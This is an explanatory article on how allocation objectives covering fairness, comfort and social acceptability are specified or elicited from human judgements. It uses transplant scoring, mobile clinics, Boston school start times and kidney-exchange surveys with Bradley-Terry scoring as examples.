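# Eliciting fairness and social acceptability for resource-allocation objectives from human judgements

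## What is an allocation objective, and what does it mean to elicit one?

An allocation objective is a formula that ranks the possible ways of distributing something scarce. Transplant networks, homelessness services and food charities increasingly use software to decide or recommend who gets what, and the software cannot choose between two allocations until somebody supplies such a formula. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) covers only scarce resources that society controls or regulates and that people have decided not to leave to a market. Donor organs are the central case, though Iran has a market in kidneys.

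A designer can specify an objective directly by choosing the criteria and how much each one counts. The alternative is to elicit the objective, which means inferring it from people's judgements or past decisions. Researchers use elicitation mostly when the objective has to cover fairness, comfort or social acceptability. An allocation is socially acceptable if the people it affects would tolerate or endorse it, including how it came about.

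### Allocation as an optimisation problem

Engineers usually write an allocation problem in one standard form. Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, use it for software that mirrors a physical system, such as a hospital network, and picks the system's next action:

choose u to minimise f(u, x), subject to g(u, x) ≤ 0

Here u is the decision, meaning everything the allocator controls, such as how many patients from each county go to each hospital. The situation, x, is the set of facts the allocator has to accept for now, such as forecast demand. The objective, f, is a function that takes a decision and a situation and returns a single number. Because the problem is to minimise f, a lower number means a better allocation. (Maximising a benefit is the same as minimising its negative.) The function g holds the constraints, the conditions every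 allocation must meet. By convention, these are written as "at most zero", so if a hospital has 50 beds and u patients go there, the constraint is u − 50 ≤ 0.

Constraints rule out allocations, and the objective ranks those that remain. Fairness can be part of either. A policymaker treats fairness as a constraint by guaranteeing each group a minimum and having the software optimize for efficiency above it. Masti and colleagues instead include fairness in the objective, f, because they think it depends on which trade-offs people find acceptable in a given context, and a fixed limit cannot express a trade-off.

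As a running example, suppose a health authority has 10 mobile clinics to share between two districts, North and South. A clinic treats 30 patients a day in North and 20 in South. Let n be the number of clinics that go North, so that 10 − n go South. A clinic can split its week between the districts, so n need not be a whole number. In the notation above, u is n. The situation x contains the two treatment rates and anything else the authority knows and cannot change today, such as how many people are ill in each district. The constraints keep n between 0 and 10, or in standard form −n ≤ 0 and n − 10 ≤ 0. The clinics treat 30n patients a day in North and 20(10 − n) in South, so n = 5 gives 150 and 100. Moving one clinic from South to North adds 30 patients a day in North and removes 20 in South.

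The example specifies everything except f. Whether it is right to treat 20 fewer patients in one district in order to treat 30 more in another depends on what the authority owes each district, which the treatment rates and constraints don't determine.

Even a perfect f would not be enough to run a real system. Das lists four questions that any allocation system has to answer: what counts as a desirable outcome, what would happen to different people under each feasible allocation, how to find the best allocation, and what incentives the system creates. The objective answers only the first. In the clinic example, the predictions are given as the numbers 30 and 20. A real health authority would have to estimate them, and poor estimates would lead to bad allocations even with a faithful objective.

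### An objective in use

The United States ranks candidates for a lung transplant with a published formula, the composite allocation score. When a donor's lungs become available, the formula gives each candidate on the waiting list points, and the candidate with the most has the highest priority. For one donor, an allocation is little more than a choice of recipient, so scoring the candidates also ranks the allocations. The table shows the formula's weights, as percentages of the available points, from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant network.

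| Part of the score | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected one-year survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected five-year survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a compatible donor hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access (under 18, or a past living donor) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

The transplant network's board approved the revision in November 2025, voting to raise the weight on placement efficiency and shrink the other weights in proportion. HRSA had found that more organs were going to patients out of the official order, an increase that correlated with the introduction of the score in 2023. The new weights are now in force, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. Many of the public comments were hostile. The University of Minnesota's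 lung transplant programme worried about children, small patients and others who are hard to match, because they often depend on donors from far away. Patients complained that the board had ignored its own lung committee.

This is a pure case of specification, in which a responsible body picked a number. Even a seemingly technical adjustment of five points out of a hundred changes who comes first.

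### Writing the formula down, or inferring it

Institutions specified allocation objectives long before they had software. Das, drawing on the political philosopher Jon Elster, describes three principles that institutions commonly use when they consider individual welfare: serve those in greatest need, those who will end up best off, or those who will gain the most. A designer can turn any of these into a formula if there is a way to measure welfare.

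An objective becomes hard to specify when the designer has to combine criteria that share no unit. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) states that organ allocation has no definite, single objective. Masti and colleagues give an example from city planning, where Pinto and colleagues built a model for placing parks, trees and green walls. Its coefficients had to reflect social, environmental and aesthetic acceptability, but no formula for those existed, so the modellers tuned the weights by hand. Masti and colleagues call this manual tuning error-prone and non-repeatable, and point out that residents may see two plans with equal scores very differently.

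They point out that the standard form assumes somebody knows f. For fairness, comfort or social acceptability, an explicit f is unavailable or very hard to obtain, and obtaining it relies almost entirely on human operators, who may be biased. They propose learning f from people's choices between whole allocations, and describe a wider trend in which objectives are "no longer designed, but elicited". The choices in their demonstration, however, came from a simulated user.

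This argument is somewhat awkward, because if the worry is that formulas depend on fallible people, elicitation depends on them too. But it changes their task. Instead of choosing numbers themselves, people judge cases, and an algorithm works out the numbers from their judgements. It can also change who is involved, because someone who could not write an objective function can still say which of two allocations seems fairer.

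The case for elicitation therefore rests heavily on the claim that judging is easier than formulating. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from human judgements, makes a similar claim about text, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. It seems plausible that few residents could say how much weight a patient in South should have relative to one in North, but that most could say whether they prefer six clinics in North and four in South to eight and two. This is still an assumption, though, and comparing clinic allocations is not much like comparing texts.

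Specification still has the advantage that people can read a table of weights and criticize it, as the commenters on the lung score did. An objective that a neural network has learned from thousands of answers is harder to criticize.

### What people are asked to compare

Elicitation usually uses paired comparisons, in which respondents judge which of two people, or which of two allocations, should be preferred. For the clinics, they could judge whether to treat a patient in North before a patient in South, or whether a split of 150 and 100 patients a day is better than some other split.

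Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that most earlier work on organ allocation confused means with ends by asking people to choose between patient A and patient B. They think people should instead say what they want the system to achieve over the long run, in terms such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. An optimiser should then work out which ranking of patients would achieve it.

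This argument is persuasive for consequences that no individual choice reveals, but people may care about more than results. Das notes that transplant systems commonly favour the sickest patients, even where transplanting healthier ones earlier might save more life overall, partly because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. Someone with that concern cares about how the system treats each person as well as how much life it saves in total.

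### Answers to questions, and decisions already made

Elicitation can draw on what people say when researchers ask them, or on what they have done. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. The designers of the US lung score used both, so the score is a convenient case for comparing them.

The network collected the stated preferences through an online exercise (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). It asked 196 people to compare pairs of criteria, such as medical urgency and survival after transplant, and say which should matter more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Participants took eight minutes on average. Software then turned their answers into a weight for each criterion.

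In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred the revealed preferences from past rankings of transplant candidates. The rules of the time sorted candidates into zones by distance from the donor hospital, and urgency counted only within a zone. A desperately ill patient 251 nautical miles away therefore ranked below a much less urgent one inside the 250-mile line. Stewart and colleagues took 6,466 of the ranked lists that these rules had produced for adult donors in 2018, each with about 400 candidates, and looked for the points formula that came closest to reproducing them. In the resulting formula, each point of medical priority (on a scale of 0 to 100) adds 0.040 to a candidate's score, and each nautical mile of distance subtracts 0.007. An extra 25 points of medical priority therefore offset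 about 143 nautical miles of extra distance.

The two methods produced very different weights. In the formula inferred from the old lists, distance made up 81% of the weight, measured by how far each factor could move a candidate's score. People who answered the questions gave placement efficiency about 10%, and the network's lung committee, which did the same exercise, gave it 9%.

The gap is partly an artefact, because the 81% comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that the figure falls a long way with more realistic distances, although distance still outweighs every other factor. The larger difficulty is that a fixed rule had generated those lists, so the analysis recovered the priorities built into the rule and cannot show whether anyone still agreed with them.

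Records of human decisions would come closer to judgement, but they have a similar weakness. Suppose the authority's dispatcher has sent seven clinics North on most days for years. An analyst can look for an objective under which seven is the best choice, an approach called inverse optimisation. But the dispatcher may have chosen seven out of habit, because a bridge was closed, or because a manager insisted. Questionnaire answers avoid these complications, but they are hypothetical; in the lung exercise, for example, nobody had to turn a patient away.

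### Operators, recipients and the public

It also matters whose judgements are elicited. Operators, such as the clinic dispatcher or a caseworker who assigns housing, make or supervise allocation decisions as part of their job. Recipients receive the resource or are waiting for it. The public pays for the system and, for organs, supplies the donors. All of them are stakeholders, which means anyone with an interest in the allocation.

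Operators are the obvious people to ask because they know the constraints, have seen many cases, and nearly always made the past decisions. But the software would then reproduce their habits. Das gives the cautionary example of the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would receive dialysis, and relied heavily on its members' ideas of social worth.

In the lung exercise, 44% of the participants were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients (including recipients' families). In one question, participants weighed urgency on the waiting list against survival after transplant, which the policy then in force balanced at 67 to 33. Hospital professionals chose 56 to 44, while the general public chose 36 to 64, nearly the reverse of the policy. Because the groups disagreed, the community's overall weights depend on whether every participant or every group counts equally.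 Alcorn reported both versions, and counting every participant equally tilted the result towards the hospital professionals.

Some of the disagreement may come from self-interest as much as from ethics. Anagnostides and colleagues observe that small rural transplant centres gain when organs travel further and urban centres lose, so staff from each have a reason to slant their answers in their own centre's favour. Patients in North and South would have the same reason to favour their own region.

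### Where the idea comes from

Lambert traces the ambition to put numbers on what people value to *The Port Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good or an evil together with its probability. In Lambert's account, it continued through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* of 1931, the first quantitative treatment. Decision analysts made this practical in the later twentieth century. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the theory of decisions with several competing criteria, for which a weighted sum became the standard model. In 1977 Thomas Saaty published the analytic hierarchy process, the method used in the lung exercise, which compares criteria in pairs. Meanwhile, health economists were running stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between alternatives and researchers estimate from those choices how much each feature counts.

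Machine learning researchers arrived at the same approach while working on a different problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good behaviour, so somebody has to define the reward. Researchers began learning the reward from human comparisons in domains where it was hard to specify, and the technique later became a standard way of training language models. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, infers the reward from observed behaviour. Lambert remarks that the literature on human feedback seldom mentions it, even though the two problems are closely related.

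By 2020, researchers had combined these strands in work on allocation. Das points to Lee and colleagues, whose system let stakeholders build models of their own views and then had the models vote, and to Freedman and colleagues, who estimated weights for kidney patients from people's judgements. Along with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, these methods adopted its assumption that rewards are fixed and well defined, like the score in a game. But human preferences change over time, and some behavioural economists doubt that they exist at all in the form the models require.

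## Why are fairness, comfort and social acceptability hard to write as a formula?

Masti and colleagues treat fairness, comfort and social acceptability as one problem because all three are hard to write as an explicit formula, but the difficulty differs in each case. Fairness has many exact formulas, which lead to different allocations. Comfort has a well-established formula, but it predicts a group's average opinion, which is of limited help with any one person. Acceptability depends on things that an allocation formula normally leaves out, such as how the decision was made and what people had before.

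### Exact formulas with different answers

In the earlier example, each of the ten mobile clinics can treat 30 patients a day in North or 20 in South. The simplest objective is the total number of patients treated. Moving a clinic from South to North always raises that total by 10, so it is highest when all ten clinics are in North, treating 300 patients a day, and South has none.

Someone who finds that unfair might prefer to make the smaller of the two numbers as large as possible. This is max-min fairness, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. The smaller number is largest when the two are equal, so 30n = 20(10 − n), which gives n = 4 and 120 patients in each district.

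Proportional fairness is a compromise that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers. The slope of log x is 1/x, so an extra patient counts for more in a district that has few. With n clinics in North, moving a small share of a clinic there from South raises North's logarithm at a rate of 30/(30n), or 1/n, per clinic and lowers South's at a rate of 20/(20(10 − n)), or 1/(10 − n). The gain and loss are equal at n = 5, which means 150 patients in North and 100 in South. The treatment rates cancel out, so the clinics would split evenly even if those in South treated only one patient a day.

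All three objectives belong to one family, alpha-fairness, which engineers use for sharing capacity in communication networks. In the form that *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives, the allocator maximises the sum, over all recipients, of

x^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where x is the amount a recipient gets and α is a number, zero or higher, that the designer picks. At α = 1 the expression would divide by zero, and the logarithm takes its place. At α = 0 the sum is simply the total. As α rises, the worse-off recipients count for more, until in the limit only the worst-off one matters. For the clinics, a little calculus gives a rule for every α above zero: the number of patients in North divided by the number in South should equal 1.5 (the ratio of the treatment rates) to the power 1/α.

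| α | Clinics in North | Patients in North | Patients in South | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 13.3% |
| 1 (proportional) | 5 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 16.7% |
| ∞ (max-min) | 4 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 20% |

The last column is the price of fairness, a measure that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced in 2011. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) defines it as the share of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up. Proportional fairness gives up 50 of the 300 patients here, and max-min fairness gives up 60.

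The price of fairness can be far higher, approaching 100% in the worst case as the number of recipients grows, according to *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026). Cao and colleagues show that the bad cases arise when one recipient could gain a great deal and all the others very little. In the example with two districts, if a clinic in South treated one patient a day, equal numbers would require nearly all the clinics to go there. They would treat about ten people in each district, and the price would be 94%. Under proportional fairness, which splits the clinics evenly, it would be 48%. The price can be much lower in real systems, and Cao and colleagues cite work by Dickerson and others that found a small price in a standard model of kidney exchange.

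The term is slightly loaded, though, because it measures every allocation against the largest total, and people disagree about whether that is the right goal.

The same name sometimes refers to two formulas. Cao and colleagues define max-min fairness by comparing what each party gets with the most it could get. North could have at most 300 patients treated and South 200. Under this definition, the authority should send five clinics to each district, which gives both half of their maximum. Counting patients directly gave North four clinics and South six. Which version is better depends on whether the quantities have a common unit. Cao and colleagues point out that analysts can rescale numbers that only express preferences, but not numbers with a meaning of their own, such as years of life after a transplant.

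None of the formulas so far uses the number of people who are ill. Suppose 600 people are ill in North and 1,200 in South. Treating the same fraction in each district takes 2.5 clinics in North, which treat 75 patients, and 7.5 in South, which treat 150. The defensible answers now run from 2.5 to 10 clinics in North, and more arithmetic will not narrow that range.

### Standards that conflict

An allocation that relies on predictions about people usually cannot meet several standards of fairness at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three natural standards are in general incompatible.

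Suppose the health authority scores each resident's chance of falling seriously ill this year, and offers home visits to those with the highest scores. The scores should be calibrated in both North and South, so that, for example, four in five people with a score of 80% fall ill in each district. It also seems fair that the people who fall ill should have the same average score in both districts, and likewise the people who stay well. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that scores can meet all of these conditions only if they predict perfectly or if the same share of people falls ill in both districts.

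Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 residents, and every resident has a calibrated risk score of either 80% or 20%. In North, 50 people have the high score and 50 the low one, so 50 fall ill (40 plus 10). In South, 25 have the high score and 75 the low one, so 35 fall ill (20 plus 15). The people who fall ill had an average score of 68% in North and 54% in South. A resident of South who is about to fall ill therefore tends to rank lower, even though the scores are calibrated in both districts. The authority could raise scores in South to close the gap, but they would then no longer be calibrated.

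The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, took this form. Critics showed that its errors fell differently on Black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were calibrated for both. Trying to meet the conditions only approximately does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to software. Consulting people cannot remove the conflict, but can at most show which condition they would rather give up.

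People may also disagree about what is fair. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people without AI expertise to assess a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which attributes to check for unfairness, which measure to apply to each, and how much unfairness to tolerate. The analysis covers the 26 who judged the model by its outcomes; the other four cared about which data it should use.

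Those 26 people made 128 pairings of an attribute with a measure. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. It requires the model's answer to stay the same when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. In 28 cases participants made up their own measure, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups and is among the measures experts use most. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different attributes. Participants also worried about attributes that no law protects, such as whether an applicant had registered a telephone, which one participant called "just nonsense".

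The group was small and mostly young, and credit ratings are not a fixed resource to be divided. Participants also set their tolerance for each pairing of attribute and fairness measure separately, so they never had to trade one strict limit against another. For applicants' age under counterfactual fairness, they allowed an average deviation of 6%, compared with a common legal benchmark of 20%, and a model might not be able to meet so many tight limits at once. Still, a designer who applied one measure throughout would have misrepresented the views of most participants.

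### Principles that institutions already follow

Hospitals, draft boards and housing offices have had to settle such questions anyway. Jon Elster uses the term "local justice" for the principles by which particular institutions share out scarce goods and unavoidable burdens. Das explains that it is local because a principle that suits one setting may not suit another. Decisions that are each locally just can still add up to an injustice if the same group keeps losing.

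Need, final outcome and expected gain are the principles closest to a formula, but even they are easy to confuse. A school that admits the most gifted pupils selects for final outcome, though it may add little to what they would have achieved elsewhere. Battlefield medics aim for the greatest gain, so they pass over people who will recover without help and people they cannot save. Das describes work with Nguyen and Garnett in which this triage principle often had a lower price of fairness than serving the most vulnerable first. They suggest this may partly explain why societies accept triage in emergencies, despite the discomfort of abandoning the worst cases.

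Elster's catalogue also includes queues, lotteries, quotas, rules based on age or sex (women and children first) and influence, as when universities favour the children of former students. Some of these are hard to capture in an objective that scores only outcomes. If two patients need the same kidney, a coin toss gives them equal chances, but only one gets the kidney. A surgeon doing a friend a favour could produce the same outcome, and such an objective would rate the two cases identically.

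### Comfort

A formula for comfort can be wrong because whether someone is cold is a fact which that person can report, whereas the fairness of an allocation is open to argument. Comfort becomes an allocation problem when people share a hospital ward or an office and one setting has to serve them all.

The standard formula for indoor thermal comfort is the predicted mean vote, which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger developed around 1970. It takes six inputs, four describing the room (air temperature, heat radiating from surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity) and two describing the occupants (clothing and physical activity). The formula calculates the imbalance between the body's heat gains and losses, then converts this into the average vote a large group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot).

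The formula predicts a mean. A predicted vote of 0 fits a ward where everyone is comfortable, but it also fits one where half the patients are slightly warm and half slightly cool. Fanger allowed for this difference with a second formula, which predicts the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied. That percentage never falls below 5%, even at a vote of 0, but the formula does not identify who those people will be. Two people in the same room, wearing similar clothes and doing the same work, have identical inputs and so get identical predictions. If one is shivering and the other is not, the prediction is wrong for at least one of them, and more accurate thermometers would not fix that.

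*FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) uses people's own requests instead. The system records the temperature each person wants, counts them as satisfied if the actual setting is within a fixed margin of it, and keeps a running tally of how often each person is satisfied. A learning algorithm then adjusts the shared setting to keep the tallies similar. If three colleagues want 20, 21 and 25 degrees and the margin is one degree, a constant 20.5 would always satisfy the first two but never the third, so a fair system has to sometimes choose a setting that satisfies the third.

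By their own measure, Zhao and colleagues improved fairness by an average of 35% over other methods across three applications. They also stress that the same person wants different temperatures when asleep, doing housework or sitting still, so a policy that was fair last month may not be fair now. Under their approach, a designer still has to specify the margin, and with a margin of three degrees, all three colleagues would count as satisfied at 22.5 degrees.

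### Acceptability

In late 2017 Boston's public schools announced new start times that an algorithm had helped produce. The plan's aims were hard to object to: later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, and priority for medically fragile pupils. It changed the times at 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017), and the superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the goal had been "the most equitable decisions for the entire school system".

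Some families learned that their school day would begin at 7:15 instead of 9:30. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that parents with children of different ages faced up to three bus schedules, and that more than 8,000 people signed a petition. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups warned that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, Metro reported. Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December.

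Part of this was an ordinary mistake in the objective. Chang blamed "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" in a letter to families, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. Disruption is measurable, and a designer who had thought of it could have added a penalty for every minute a school's start time moved.

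But measuring change from the present treats the present as legitimate, and people in Boston also disagreed about whether it was. Chang's letter describes the existing start times as the inequitable product of past decisions, which the new policy was meant to correct, but parents had arranged their jobs and childcare around those times. The teachers' union pointed out that withdrawing the policy was also bad news for schools that start at 9:30 and finish after four, and for families who had been pleased about later high school starts.

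A formula can account for history, but only after someone decides whose history counts. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) includes a version of proportional fairness that multiplies together the parties' gains over a starting point, rather than the full amounts they receive. Suppose South regards four of the ten clinics, worth 80 patients a day, as already its own. The best plan under this version gives North three clinics and South seven, whereas the ordinary version gives each five. North's residents may reply that South only has those four clinics because of an old injustice, and the formula can't settle that dispute.

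The way a decision is made is even harder to include. Roy Karp, a parent, complained in another report by WBUR (2017) that the district tends to announce major changes first and react to unhappy families afterwards, and called the plan a "fait accompli". In the standard form, an objective f(u, x) depends on the decision u and the situation x. If the same timetable had come out of a year of public meetings, u would have been the same, and so would its score, unless someone had recorded in x how the decision was made. Even then, an optimiser could do little with that information, because it chooses the timetable and not the process for deciding on it.

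San Francisco handled a similar change differently. Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sebastien Martin built a tool that let school officials explore thousands of nearly optimal timetables and see how each affected bus costs, community preferences and existing routines (*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*). The district changed start times across its 133 schools in 2021, saving more than $5 million a year on transport. In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

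That is encouraging, but it comes from the professional society that published the research, and two cities in different years are a weak comparison. San Francisco's timetable may already have been less disruptive. The project does show that a district can leave acceptability out of the formula and still take account of it. The software handled bus costs, which have a formula, and officials then chose among the results using criteria that have none.

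### The case for writing it down

Despite these difficulties, formulas can still be worth writing. The model for siting parks, trees and green walls, which Masti and colleagues give as an example of a bad formula, looks better in the original paper. *Optimal Placement of Nature-Based Solutions for Urban Challenges* (Pinto, Russo and Sudoso, 2025) bases most of its numbers on published research, such as how far a park cools the ground or how much fine dust a green wall absorbs. Pinto and colleagues rescaled the terms of the objective to a common range and weighted them equally. The numbers they picked by hand were those for residents' access to greenery, which they call fairness. Masti and colleagues say the coefficients also had to encode social and aesthetic acceptability, but the model has no terms for either.

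The hand-picked numbers are open to criticism. The model divides a city into 10-metre squares. A square of park scores up to 10 and counts for residents up to about 50 metres away. A green roof scores at most 2 and counts only for people in its own square. Someone who happily walks five minutes to a park could fairly object that the model treats it as worth nothing to them.

A deeper problem is that the fairness term is a plain total, like the objective that sent all ten clinics North. It multiplies access by the local share of the population and adds up the results across the map, so it rewards greenery near large numbers of people and gives no extra weight to reaching those who have least. Pinto and colleagues checked inequality afterwards using the Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality), and it fell in their tests on six Italian cities, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

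An explicit formula can also be tested without relying on anyone's intuitions about particular cases. Mathematicians can prove whether it satisfies axioms, which are general conditions that a fair rule ought to meet. Cao and colleagues list four that proportional fairness satisfies. It wastes nothing, it treats parties alike if the model does not distinguish them, its result is the same whatever units each party's benefit is measured in, and that result does not change when options that nobody would have chosen are removed.

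The clinic example shows why the condition about units matters. Suppose a consultation takes half an hour in North and an hour in South, and the authority decides to count hours of care instead of patients. A clinic now provides 15 hours a day in North and 20 in South. The plan with the largest total changes from all ten clinics in North to all ten in South, although the clinics and patients are the same. Equalising the two districts now takes 5.7 clinics in North instead of four, while proportional fairness still places five there.

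Suppose we count patients again, and a new rule limits North to seven clinics. Without the limit, neither proportional fairness nor Cao and colleagues' version of max-min fairness would send North more than five. With it, proportional fairness still sends five, but the max-min version drops to 4.1, because the most patients North could get falls from 300 to 210, which reduces its claim. Some people will find that absurd. Others think a party's claim should depend on its prospects, and the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built a bargaining rule that replaces the condition about unused options with one based on that idea. Because the principle is stated, people can argue about it before any patient is affected.

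*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* says only that such derivations might be seen as justifying α = 1. That caution seems right, since the justification works only for people who accept the axioms, and the axioms help little with comfort or acceptability. It also matters that the parents in Boston objected to a list of start times, which they could judge at a glance without studying the objective behind it.

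A designer can therefore keep the formula and ask people only about the part in dispute, which for the clinics could be the value of α. Suppose a resident prefers five clinics in each district to six in North and four in South. If alpha-fairness describes their view at all, their α is above roughly two-thirds. Someone more averse to inequality would also prefer four in North and six in South to five in each, which implies an even higher α.

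## How do choices between two people become weights in an allocation algorithm?

A resident's choice between two ways of sharing the clinics narrows the range of α, the only free parameter in alpha-fairness. Patients who differ in age, health and habits are harder because the designer needs a weight for each kind of patient, and there is no standard formula for these weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, were the first to demonstrate in full how to get such weights from members of the public. They started by asking an open question about what should matter and finished by simulating transplants.

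They ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017, and called the work a proof of concept whose numbers no real exchange should adopt directly. The method is still in use. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study, people choose between pairs of kidney patients and also talk through their reasoning.

### Trading donors

More than 90,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2025, and most wait three to five years for one from a deceased donor, according to *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026). Some have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors.

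Suppose a kidney exchange has three patient-donor pairs. Patients 1 and 3 have blood type B and donors with type A, while patient 2 has type A and a donor with type B. Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, because patient 2's donor has only one kidney to give. Two people get a transplant either way, and in a standard algorithm, technical details of the solver determine whether patient 1 or patient 3 goes without.

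Swaps can also run in a loop through three or four pairs, called a cycle. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney, and this keeps cycles short. (Exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own. The mathematics treats them in much the same way.)

A large pool has far too many combinations for a committee to search, so exchanges solve an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible cycle c has a variable x_c, which is 1 if the cycle goes ahead and 0 if it does not:

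choose the x_c to maximise Σ w_c x_c, with each pair in at most one chosen cycle

Here w_c is the total weight of the transplants in the cycle. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the program maximises the number of transplants. Unequal weights favour some patients over others. Committees usually set the weights in a way that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc. For example, weights in the American scheme at the time depended partly on which hospital had registered the pair.

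### What the public was asked

Freedman and colleagues first had to find out which attributes people would accept as reasons to prioritize one patient over another. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person named four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to.

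Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drinking (53 to 5) and general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 to 9). The researchers kept only these three and dropped having dependents, which came fourth (18 to 5). Most people rejected race, and leaving it out of the descriptions gives partial protection against racial bias.

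People answer open questions like this with what comes to mind, which is not quite the same as what they would accept. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it. Only nine people said a criminal record should matter, but Freedman and colleagues point out that perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly.

The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, choosing which of the two fictional patients should get the only kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. The survey took seven minutes on average, so the average decision took at most about 15 seconds.

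| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | none | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

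The percentages show how often people chose each profile across all the comparisons in which it appeared. People penalized heavy drinking more than cancer in remission, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank was chosen more often overall than a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer in remission.

### From choices to scores

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is closely related to chess ratings. It gives each profile a positive score p, and treats each comparison as a contest that the higher score is more likely to win:

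P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Equal scores mean an even split. A score three times as high means that the model expects 75% of people to choose that profile.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Under the model, the ratio of two patients' scores equals the odds of choosing one over the other, so a's score should be 1.70 times b's (63/37), and b's should be 1.38 times c's (58/42). Multiplying these ratios makes a's score 2.35 times c's, but the direct comparison between a and c makes it 2.57 times c's (72/28).

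No set of scores can match all three results exactly. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can fix a's at 1, which leaves two scores to fit to three percentages. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed answers most probable. The resulting scores are 1 for a, about 0.57 for b and about 0.40 for c. They predict 64, 71 and 59 choices out of 100, compared with the observed 63, 72 and 58.

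The individual predictions are slightly off, but the totals agree. Patient a won 135 of 200 comparisons, and the model predicts 64 + 71 = 135. A Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood always reproduces each profile's total wins. So when everybody judges every pair, as in the kidney survey, the scores rank profiles in the same order as a simple count of wins, and the model adds only the distances between the scores. The model is more useful when people see only some of the pairs, because it then corrects for some profiles having faced stronger opponents.

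Most real surveys would have to work that way. Ten attributes with two values each would make 1,024 profiles and over half a million pairs. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that scales better, in which each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed factor. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies the score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13, and cancer in remission by 0.29. These factors come from matching the published results to the profiles by number, because the results appear to be out of order with the rest of the table and multiply consistently only when matched this way.

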